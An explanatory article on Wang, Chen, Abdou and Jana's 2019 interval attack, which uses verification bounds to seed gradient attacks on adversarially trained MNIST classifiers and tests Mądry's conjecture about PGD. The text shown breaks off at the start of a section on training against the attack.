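# Interval attacks: using symbolic interval bounds to find adversarial examples (Wang, Chen, Abdou and Jana, 2019)

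## What adversarial training was believed to guarantee in 2017 and 2018

In 2019, Shiqi Wang, Yizheng Chen, Ahmed Abdou and Suman Jana published the interval attack, a method for making an image classifier fail. It uses a tool from formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs, to choose a starting point near an image for an ordinary gradient attack. The method challenged a 2017 conjecture that a network trained to withstand one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), would also withstand every other attack that uses gradients.

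### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class, then predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example, which verification researchers also call a violation, is a misclassified input within an allowed distance of a test image. Distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum distance allowed.

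Most of the experiments use MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the usual budget is ε = 0.3, so an attacker can change each pixel independently by up to 0.3 as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The allowed region around an image is therefore a box in 784 dimensions. A budget above 0.5 would make the task impossible, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform gray.

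Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly. A one-step gradient attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

The attack success rate is the percentage of test images for which an attack produces a misclassified input. Robust accuracy is the percentage that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack might fool the network on more images.

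### The min-max objective and PGD

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and an attack changes the image to raise it. Mądry and colleagues put both into one objective:

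min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

PGD is an approximate way to solve the attacker's problem. It starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

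The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the region to the nearest allowed value. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps with α = 0.01, enough to move a pixel from its original value to either limit. A random restart runs the attack again from another random point.

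Adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and updates the network's weights using the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem supports this method because it shows that the gradient at the perturbation that truly maximizes the loss gives a direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only local maxima (points where no small change increases the loss). Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on experiments showing that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

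Their paper uses the word "guarantee" about the inner maximum. If the true maximum for an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it. But PGD yields only a lower bound on that maximum. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) makes this point about adversarial training in general. The guarantee therefore depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum.

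### The case for PGD as the "ultimate" first-order adversary

One would expect PGD to do badly at the inner problem, because the loss is a very uneven function of the pixels and earlier researchers had treated the problem as intractable. To examine the maxima, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

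The maxima were distinct. They were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. But their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers, and were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". They compared this to cryptography, where a scheme only has to hold against adversaries with limited computing power. Nearly all optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, so security against them seemed a reasonable goal.

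They cautioned that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much larger loss, and only suggested that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. If PGD reaches such a maximum from a fraction p of starting points, n independent random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 100,000 starts miss, p is below about 3 in 100,000 for that image, with 95% confidence. This is a strong result about PGD from random starts, but it covers only ten images and does not apply to attacks that choose their starting points differently.

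Their own MNIST results already showed that PGD's starting point mattered. Their adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate without any attack, and the table gives its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3.

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using twenty starts instead of one lowered the network's accuracy by 2.8 points, twice as much as adding 60 steps did. Between the weakest and the strongest setting, the number of misclassified images rose from 680 to 1,070 out of 10,000. This seems slightly inconsistent with the maxima all having similar values. The explanation is probably that misclassification depends on crossing a threshold, so when an image's maxima cluster near the decision boundary, small differences in loss determine whether the attack succeeds. The table does not show where accuracy would stop falling.

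### The MNIST challenge and an outside check

For their MNIST challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited others to attack an adversarially trained network, publishing its architecture and training code but keeping its weights secret. Entrants submitted perturbed versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The group wanted to measure the network's robustness more accurately and hoped the contest might produce new kinds of attack. They released the weights in October 2017 and in November began ranking white-box attacks, which have full access to the network. Their baseline attack, 100-step PGD, reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52% with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts.

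The network is small, with two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and a fully connected layer. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. In effect, the layer makes three copies of the image and sets pixel values below some threshold to zero.

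A perturbation that stays under the threshold therefore has no effect, which is a sensible defense. But the gradient there is also zero, so it gives PGD no signal that a larger change to that pixel would matter. This may be part of why restarts helped, since a different start can put the pixel on the other side of the threshold.

In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which supported adversarial training. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers with gradients that were missing, random or useless. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

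Mądry's adversarial training withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, who wrote that their attacks did not invalidate its claims. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, close to the 45.8% in the original paper. Most competing defenses had failed the same test, but it was a weaker test of the conjecture because the optimizer for budgets of this kind was again PGD. Where a defense covered both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues also evaluated only the larger one, so they did not examine the MNIST network.

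### What exact solvers found

A solver can also search for adversarial examples without following gradients. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the solver can encode the whole network as a set of constraints and determine whether any point in the allowed region gets the wrong label. Given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill looked for the nearest adversarial example to each of ten MNIST images on two networks, one of them adversarially trained by Mądry's recipe. For each image, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient method, and then used a solver called Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the search radius shrinks until the solver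 proves that no adversarial examples remain within it, so the last one found is provably the nearest. The method was slow, and Reluplex timed out on some cases.

Tjeng and colleagues made the approach two to three orders of magnitude faster. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative within the region gets one such variable, which records whether the unit is on or off. Before solving, they computed bounds on every unit's input over the region, which showed that many units were always on or always off and needed no variable.

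The next table gives some of their MNIST results, as percentages of test images with an adversarial example. "Certified" training minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss instead of the loss at points that PGD finds. The last column gives the percentage of images that the solver could not prove safe.

| Network | ε | PGD found | Solver found | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
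| PGD-trained, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |

The solver succeeded on every image where PGD did, and on some where PGD failed. For the fully connected network, PGD missed 71 of 974 vulnerable images, about 7%. For the certified networks, the share it missed grew with the budget, from 6% at ε = 0.1 to 20% at ε = 0.4. But only the first two networks were adversarially trained. Both were tested only at ε = 0.1, and PGD missed few of their vulnerable images. The evidence for PGD-trained networks at ε = 0.3 was indirect.

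Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which examples PGD misses. An attack succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of points from which its steps lead to that example. With a single random start, PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached the maximum allowed. They pointed out that one could therefore make a network look robust to PGD simply by pushing its adversarial examples toward the edge of the allowed region.

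*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows one case in detail. The image is a handwritten eight from the MNIST test set, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. After 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. A solver then found an image within the same budget that the network classified as a two. The network was trained with provable bounds rather than by Mądry's method, but the reasons PGD missed this image are general.

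The misclassified point lay in a corner of the allowed region. PGD takes steps of a set size and clips the result, so unless the step size shrinks enough, it can bounce between the edges without reaching the corner. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a related problem in which PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle on inputs that resist the attack, so further steps are wasted. Over much of the region, the gradient also pointed toward a different, harmless part of the boundary, which a smaller step size does not fix.

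A failed PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness because PGD evaluates the network only at the points along its path, and the outputs at those points do not determine the outputs elsewhere in the box. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

At the larger budget, that was hard to show for a network trained by Mądry's method alone. When Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network by this method and attacked it with PGD at ε = 0.3, the error rate was 3.73%. Their exact solver, with a ten-minute limit, could not improve on the trivial upper bound of 100%. Xiao, Tjeng, Shafiullah and Mądry got further with a network they had trained to be easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues report that PGD fooled that network on 7.95% of test images at ε = 0.3, and that an exact solver proved the true figure was at most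 19.32%.

None of this contradicted the conjecture, strictly read, because it concerned first-order attacks and a mixed-integer solver is not one. Mądry and colleagues had allowed that better maxima might exist and had claimed only that following gradients would not find them. An attack would contradict that claim only if it reached such maxima by following gradients, on a network trained against PGD.

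## How the interval attack turns verification bounds into a search direction

PGD's success depends on where it starts, and a random start doesn't use what the attacker knows about the network. In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed bounds on the network's output over a box around the current image and used the slope of those bounds to choose a better start. The bounds come from two verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, which Wang and Jana built with other researchers at Columbia University in 2018.

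### Plain and symbolic intervals

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If a lies in [0, 1] and b lies in [2, 3], then b − a lies in [1, 3]. A verifier can start with a box of inputs, defined by a range for each pixel, and compute the resulting ranges layer by layer through the network. The result is sound, meaning that each output range contains every value the network can produce on the box. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the box contains no adversarial example. Otherwise, the box may contain one, or the ranges may be too wide to rule one out.

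The bounds from plain interval arithmetic are usually too wide, because it treats two quantities as independent even when both depend on the same input. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with 2x − x for x in [0, 1] in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduced ReluVal. Plain arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], but the expression equals x, so its true range is [0, 1].

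ReluVal avoids this by storing each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear functions of the network's input, a pair called a symbolic interval. It records 2x and −x, adds them and gets x. In a larger example, the inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove this. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in one neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. The symbolic result is x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16] and therefore proves the goal.

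ReluVal carries symbolic bounds through a layer of weights by building the new upper bound from the old upper bounds where weights are positive and from the old lower bounds where they are negative. If a ReLU's input is positive everywhere in the box, its equations pass through unchanged, and if it is negative everywhere, the output is zero. If the sign varies, no single linear function describes the output. ReluVal then replaces the equations with the constant range [0, u], where u is the highest value the input can take, and loses the neuron's dependence on the pixels. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

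### Neurify's parallel lines

When its bounds are too loose, ReluVal cuts the box in half along one input and analyzes each half. This worked for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that ReluVal always timed out on MNIST networks once each pixel could change by 5 or more of its 255 gray levels, or about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

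Their new verifier, Neurify, replaces the constant range with two sloped lines. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Each line is at most −ul/(u − l) from the true output, and Wang and colleagues proved that no other linear bound has a smaller maximum error. For l = −1 and u = 1, the maximum error is 0.5, compared with 1 for ReluVal's constant range. On three fully connected MNIST networks, these bounds gave output ranges with average widths of 52, 102 and 624, while plain interval arithmetic gave 112, 230 and 1,271.

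The lines are not tighter everywhere, since the lower one falls below zero when z is negative and a ReLU's output never does. For an attack, the important difference is that the lines keep a slope. For example, a small network in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026), whose verifier uses Neurify's relaxation, computes the larger of x and y, both in [0, 1], as x + max(0, y − x). The true output range is [0, 1], and plain intervals give [0, 2]. Neurify's lines have a slope of ½ here, so the output lies between (x + y)/2 and (x + y + 1)/2, and therefore in [0, 1.5]. ReluVal's constant range would give the bounds x and x + 1, which do not depend on y. A search that followed their slope would never change y, although raising y can increase the output as much as raising x.

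Neurify could already find violations. It gives the relaxed network to a linear solver, which returns a candidate, and then checks that candidate on the real network. If the candidate is a false alarm, Neurify picks an undecided ReLU, splits it into an "on" case and an "off" case, and tries again. A ReLU is undecided if its input can have either sign in the box. With n undecided ReLUs, this can lead to 2ⁿ cases. The interval attack uses the bounds without the solver or the splitting.

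### The interval gradient

Wang and colleagues define the interval gradient as the slope of the symbolic bounds on the output. In their example, x ranges over [0, 1] and the bounds are 2x and 2x + 3, so the interval gradient is 2. The gap of 3 between the bounds reflects their uncertainty and doesn't affect the gradient.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies by 1 at every ReLU that is on at the current point and by 0 at every ReLU that is off. The interval gradient, with Neurify's lines, instead multiplies by u/(u − l) at each undecided ReLU, which is the share of the ReLU's input range above zero. In the network that computes the larger of x and y, the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) on one half of the square and (0, 1) on the other, and the interval gradient is their average, (½, ½). On a box so small that no ReLU is undecided, the two gradients are equal. The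 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same link between verification and backpropagation, and lists another verifier, FastLin, that relaxes ReLUs with parallel lines.

The interval attack could help on Mądry's MNIST network, where the first layer's threshold leaves some pixels with a zero gradient. If the box of inputs being searched is wide enough to reach the threshold, the interval gradient can show that a larger change to such a pixel would affect the output.

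The lines do not always stay parallel. In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper bounds can have different ranges, and the tighter version of Neurify's relaxation gives each its own slope. A looser version uses one shared slope. The 2019 paper describes the bounds as parallel, which in a deep network is true in general only of the looser version. For bounds that are not parallel, Wang and colleagues propose an average:

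g_I = (1/n) · Σᵢ dEqᵢ/dx

Here Eq₁ to Eqₙ are the n functions that bound the output. Wang et al. present this as one workable choice and leave open which bounds and which estimate are best.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already described the attack in November 2018 in *MixTrain*, which proposed a faster way to train networks that a verifier can prove robust. The text defines the interval gradient as a slope, but the pseudocode differentiates the loss of the worst-case output, the least favorable scores that the bounds allow. The pseudocode's gradient gives the direction in which to move the whole box to make its worst case worse, whereas the 2019 version follows the slope of the bounds inside a fixed box.

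### The algorithm

The attack has four parameters besides the budget ε: the number of rounds t, the step size α, the initial half-width ε₀ of the box, and a growth factor p.

1. Draw a box of half-width ε₀ around the current image and compute bounds on the network's outputs.
2. If the bounds prove the box safe, multiply its half-width by p and compute them again. Stop when the proof fails or the half-width reaches ε/2.
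3. Compute the interval gradient g_I over this box and add α · g_I to the image.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. Run the network on the new image. If the network misclassifies it, the attack has succeeded. If not, go back to step 1, for up to t rounds.
6. If no round succeeds, run PGD from the last image.

The interval gradient is useful only when the box is neither very small nor very large. In a very small box, almost no ReLUs are undecided, so the interval gradient is nearly the ordinary gradient and leads to the same local maximum. In a very large box, the bounds are loose and the slope depends little on the particular image. For a ReLU in the first layer, the share of the input range above zero approaches ½ as the box grows, whatever the image is. Errors from early layers also grow as they pass through later ones. The smallest box that the bounds cannot prove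 safe is a reasonable compromise, since the bounds are still fairly accurate and the box might contain a violation. Its size also adapts to the image, since images that are easier to attack tend to get smaller boxes.

PGD has to finish the search for two reasons. Failing to prove a box safe does not identify an adversarial example, and there may not be one. The interval gradient also need not be zero at a maximum. For example, g(x) = 3x − 4·max(0, x) peaks at x = 0, but over a box of half-width w centered there, the interval gradient is +1, so the search moves past the peak. The gradient reaches zero only when the box is centered at x = w/2. Wang, Chen and colleagues state on their poster for the attack that the interval gradient alone cannot converge to an optimum and that the error is proportional to the size of the input range. Ordinary gradients do not have this error, so PGD can complete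 the climb.

The released code, *interval_attack.py*, differs from the pseudocode in several ways. The half-width starts at 0.01 and triples until it reaches the cap, so for ε = 0.3 the boxes have half-widths of 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.15. The script then selects the wrong class with the highest upper bound and uses only the sign of the slope for each pixel. Its step is at least 1, the full range of a pixel, so clipping always puts the image in a corner of the allowed region. PGD can have trouble reaching corners, as Gowal and colleagues showed with a handwritten eight. If the bounds still prove the largest box safe, the script takes no interval step in that round, but the pseudocode takes one anyway.

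The script also runs a gradient attack before each interval step and after the last one, so each interval step starts from a point where the gradient attack has already failed. The default gradient attack is a function called "blob", which takes 200 signed steps and adds to each image's gradient a term computed from the other images in the batch. Blob runs even when the user selects PGD because a condition in the code is always true, apparently by mistake. The script repeats this procedure from 50 starting points (the original image and 49 random ones), with three interval rounds for each of the first two and one for each of the rest. Results from the default script therefore combine the effects of the interval steps, the blob attack and the random restarts.

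### A worked example

The following function, made up for illustration, has one input instead of 784:

f(x) = 4 · max(0, x − 0.2) − x

The attacker starts at x = 0, can move anywhere in [−1, 1] and needs f(x) > 1.5. At x = 0 the ReLU is off and the gradient is −1, so PGD moves left and stops at x = −1, where f(x) is only 1. f(x) exceeds 1.5 only above x ≈ 0.77, and its maximum is f(1) = 2.2.

The budget is 1, so the largest box the attack can use is [−0.5, 0.5]. Over this box the ReLU's input ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, which gives Neurify's lines a slope of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3. The ReLU's output therefore lies between 0.3x − 0.06 and 0.3x + 0.15. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting x gives

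0.2x − 0.24 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.2x + 0.6

The interval gradient is +0.2, opposite in sign to the ordinary gradient. One step with α = 2 moves x to 0.4. The value there is only 0.4, but the ReLU is now on and the ordinary gradient is +3, so PGD climbs to x = 1 and finds the violation.

The result depends on the size of the box:

| Half-width of the box | Slope of the ReLU's bounds | Interval gradient |
|---|---|---|
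| 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

A half-width of 0.3 reaches past the point where the ReLU turns on, but the interval gradient still points the wrong way. The worst-case gradient in the *MixTrain* pseudocode also changes sign at a half-width of 0.4, going from −1 at 0.3 to +3 at 0.5.

In this example, even the largest box is provably safe, because the upper bound over it is at most 0.7. The attack in the pseudocode still takes the step and succeeds, because the slope inside the box happens to point toward a violation outside it. Under the rule in the released script, the attack would take no step from x = 0.

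Random restarts would also solve this problem. PGD succeeds from any starting point above 0.2, and those points make up 40% of the interval, so ten random starts would all fail only about 0.6% of the time. The example shows how the interval attack works, but not that it has an advantage over random restarts. An advantage is more plausible in 784 dimensions. If success required 20 pixels to start on the correct side, each with an independent 40% chance, a random start would work about once in 90 million tries, while the interval gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once. Real networks may not behave like this, so only experiments can show whether the advantage exists.

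### Is it a first-order attack?

Whether the interval attack contradicts the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues depends on what "first-order" means. In *MixTrain*, Wang and colleagues describe the conjecture's attacker as one who can use "first order gradients of the NN in arbitrary ways" but no higher-order gradients. The interval attack is first-order by this definition, because the interval gradient is the slope of a linear function, the attack computes no second derivatives, and the last stage is ordinary PGD. The notes that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) published with their code also call it a "new first-order attack".

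But Mądry and colleagues worded the conjecture more narrowly, to cover only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, and their introduction refers to "local first order information". An ordinary gradient describes the network at one point. The interval attack needs the weights of every layer to compute the bounds l and u for each ReLU, and the resulting slope depends on how the network can behave across a whole box. Gradients at a few points would not provide these bounds.

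The narrow reading fits the text better. The broad reading would include the mixed-integer solver used by Tjeng and colleagues, which also needs no second derivatives but is clearly not the kind of attack the conjecture was about. On the narrow reading, the interval attack does not refute the conjecture, because it uses information that the adversary in the conjecture does not have.

There is still a good argument for the broad reading. The conjecture was limited to first-order methods partly because of computing power, so what matters in practice is whether an attacker has enough compute to run the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that interval gradients take little computation compared with second-order ones. They also say that the best bounding methods are hundreds of times slower than an ordinary forward pass, but that is still practical on a small MNIST network. An attacker who can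 backpropagate through a network normally has its weights already, so a defense that fails once the attacker uses them to compute bounds offers little security. And when the attack succeeds in its PGD stage, ordinary gradients do lead to the violation from some starting point, even if random restarts rarely find one.

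## What the experiments of 2018 and 2019 found

The interval attack first appeared in November 2018, in a section of *MixTrain*. The paper used it to motivate provable training, since a defender whose adversarially trained network fails against a new attack has a reason to want proofs. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two fully connected networks trained with PGD and on five networks trained with the paper's own method, also called MixTrain. In January and February 2019, Shiqi Wang entered the attack in the MNIST challenge. This added a test on Mądry's convolutional network and a comparison with other researchers' attacks.

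A separate paper followed in June 2019, when Wang and colleagues presented it as a talk at *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Long Beach, California. The workshop limited papers to four pages and had no official proceedings. Wang gives the acceptance rate for talks as 4 out of 68.

### The comparison with PGD and CW

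Wang and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, using 1,024 randomly selected test images. All three had gone through Mądry's adversarial training. Two are fully connected networks, a small one with two hidden layers of 512 units and a large one with five of 2,048. The third is the convolutional network from the MNIST challenge. The CW attack is a gradient attack like PGD, but its loss is based on the margin between class scores.

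The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack, followed by the attack success rates.

| Network | Accuracy | PGD | CW | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 98.1% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Large fully connected | 98.8% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional (MNIST challenge) | 98.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

The interval attack fooled about 174 more of the 1,024 images than PGD did on the small fully connected network, and about 102 more on the large one. The choice of test images can't explain differences this large.

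For these two networks, Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same amount of time. Twenty iterations of the interval attack took 53.9 seconds on the small network and 466.5 seconds on the large one. In the same time, PGD or CW could run about 7,200 iterations on the small network and 42,000 on the large one. One interval iteration therefore took as long as about 360 PGD steps on the small network and 2,100 on the large one. The interval attack still found more adversarial examples.

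The strength of this result depends on how Wang and colleagues used the PGD iterations. They report a setting of 40 steps of size 0.01, so 7,200 iterations would allow 180 random restarts and 42,000 would allow 1,050. That would be a strong baseline. But they don't say that they used the iterations for restarts, and a single run of 7,200 steps would be much weaker, since PGD with a fixed step size tends to settle or cycle long before that. The released script doesn't resolve this because it loads only the convolutional network's weights.

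Wang and colleagues make no claim of equal time for the convolutional network.

### Checking the 47% figure

Wang and colleagues report in both the paper's abstract and their poster that the interval attack finds on average 47% more violations than PGD, in relative terms. This is the mean of three gains given in the paper: 43%, 38% and 61%.

The second gain, printed as 38%, is wrong. On the large fully connected network, the success rate rose from 34.4% to 44.4%, a gain of 29%. The 38% matches the gain over CW's success rate of 32.2%. The mistake goes back to the 2018 paper, whose table gives the interval attack's ratio on this network as 1.38 but gives CW's ratio in the same row relative to PGD.

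Correcting the second gain gives a mean of about 44.5%, which changes the headline figure very little. The correction is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the success rates in the paper's table alone.

The choice of average has a larger effect. The convolutional network has the most influence on a mean of relative gains, because PGD's success rate on it is so low that an increase of 4.4 percentage points is a 61% relative gain. If the success rates are summed over all three networks instead, the interval attack finds 39% more violations than PGD.

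The convolutional network's baseline is a more serious problem. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reports that a single run of PGD lowers this network's accuracy to about 92.5%, a success rate of about 7.5%. With 50 random starts and 200 steps, PGD lowers it to 89.49%, a success rate of 10.5%. The 7.2% in Wang and colleagues' table therefore looks like the result of PGD without restarts.

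The interval attack's 11.6% matches its best entry on the challenge leaderboard, which left the network 88.42% accurate on all 10,000 test images. That entry probably used restarts, since the released script makes 50 starts by default. PGD with 50 restarts left the network 89.62% accurate on the leaderboard, so the interval attack's relative gain over it is about 12%, not 61%. With 12% for the third network, the mean gain over the three networks falls to about 28%.

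### The MNIST challenge leaderboard

The leaderboard kept by Madry and colleagues allows a better comparison, because every entry attacks the same 10,000 images on the same network and the organizers checked each one. These are the main white-box entries up to February 2019:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 |
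| Logit-difference attack (Samarth Gupta) | May 2018 | 88.85% | 1,115 |
| Distributionally adversarial attack | August 2018 | 88.79% | 1,121 |
| Interval attack | January 6, 2019 | 88.59% | 1,141 |
| Distributionally adversarial attack, merged settings | January 13, 2019 | 88.56% | 1,144 |
| Interval attack | February 28, 2019 | 88.42% | 1,158 |

In its best entry, the interval attack fooled the network on 410 more images than one run of PGD. Restarts alone account for 290 of those. The interval attack beat the best earlier attack by 14 images in 10,000.

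Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2019 that their attack had the best result on the challenge so far, which was probably correct. One entry in the challenge's list seems to contradict this because it gives an accuracy of 88.06% for an adaptive version of the distributionally adversarial attack and is dated February 29, 2019. But 2019 was not a leap year, and the entry's place in the list, which is otherwise in order of date, fits February 2020.

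The rival attack also matters because the blob function in *interval_attack.py* implements it. PGD perturbs each image separately, but Zheng and colleagues perturb a batch of images together. To each image's gradient they add a weighted average of the gradients across the batch, with more weight on similar images, and a term that pushes the images apart. The blob function uses the same weight of 1.1 that Zheng and colleagues report for their best result.

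If Wang's entries used the script's default settings, they included blob, the strongest earlier attack, and ran it up to about 100 times per image, while Zheng and colleagues used 50 starts. Some of Wang's lead of 20 to 37 images over their August entry could therefore come from the extra runs and not from interval gradients.

The script has a mode that runs blob without interval steps, so giving that mode the same number of runs would have isolated the effect of the interval gradient. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison or the settings behind their leaderboard entries.

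The leaderboard therefore shows that the interval attack was competitive with the best attacks of its time, but is weak evidence that the interval gradient was the reason. The results on the fully connected networks are better evidence, provided that PGD used its time for restarts.

### Two images with 100,000 starts

The strongest evidence for the interval gradient comes from a much smaller experiment. Wang and colleagues repeated Mądry's 100,000-start PGD test on two images, and also ran it with CW and the interval attack.

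PGD found no adversarial example for either image. Its final losses were concentrated between 0 and 1, and CW's were similarly concentrated. The interval attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples from its 100,000 starts, with losses spread over a much wider range.

PGD failed in all 100,000 tries, so its chance of success per start was below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The interval attack's chance was above one half, at least 16,000 times higher. The extra computation in an interval step can't account for a difference that large, and no realistic number of restarts would make up for it. On these images, the interval gradient moved the search to places where PGD works and where random starts almost never land.

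Wang and colleagues picked the two images at random from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, so the experiment can't show how common such images are. It also leaves out images on which PGD succeeds and the interval attack fails. The success rates show only how much larger one group is than the other. The paper doesn't identify the network, but the same figure appeared in the 2018 paper. The only PGD-trained networks on which that paper reports interval attacks are the two fully connected ones, so the network was probably one of those.

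### What this means for the conjecture

Wang and colleagues concluded that PGD is not the "ultimate" first-order adversary. Their histograms do undermine the reasoning behind the conjecture that it is. Mądry and colleagues had taken the narrow range of losses as a sign that any much better maxima would be hard to find with gradients. On these two images PGD's losses were just as concentrated, yet there were many better maxima, and PGD could reach them from a suitable starting point. A narrow histogram from random starts is therefore poor evidence that PGD has come close to the true maximum.

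The interval attack can disprove the conjecture only if interval gradients count as first-order information, and Mądry's wording probably excludes them. The distributionally adversarial attack avoids that dispute because it uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the inputs and the distances between images. With the same 200 steps and 50 starts, it fooled the challenge network on 70 more images than PGD. Zheng and colleagues called it the first first-order attack that could outperform PGD at this kind of budget. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, though, it and PGD were almost equal, leaving accuracy at 44.98% and 45.09%. It is a cleaner counterexample than the interval attack, but its advantage is small, and the conjecture ruled out only "significantly" better maxima.

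Mądry also made the practical claim that a network trained to resist PGD would resist other attacks too. The two fully connected networks are a poor test of this because they did not resist PGD, which fooled them on more than a third of the images. The challenge network is a better test. Its error rate was 10.4% under restarted PGD and 11.6% under the best attack of early 2019, so for that network Mądry's claim held up fairly well against the attacks of the time.

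An upper limit on robust accuracy can still fall if a stronger attack finds more adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues wrote on their poster that even 100,000 starts may not find every adversarial example, so researchers need stronger attacks until someone verifies the network.

### Training against the interval attack

Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network on examples found by the interval attack, at ε = 0.3. This is a natural response if adversarial training protects mainly against the attack it uses.

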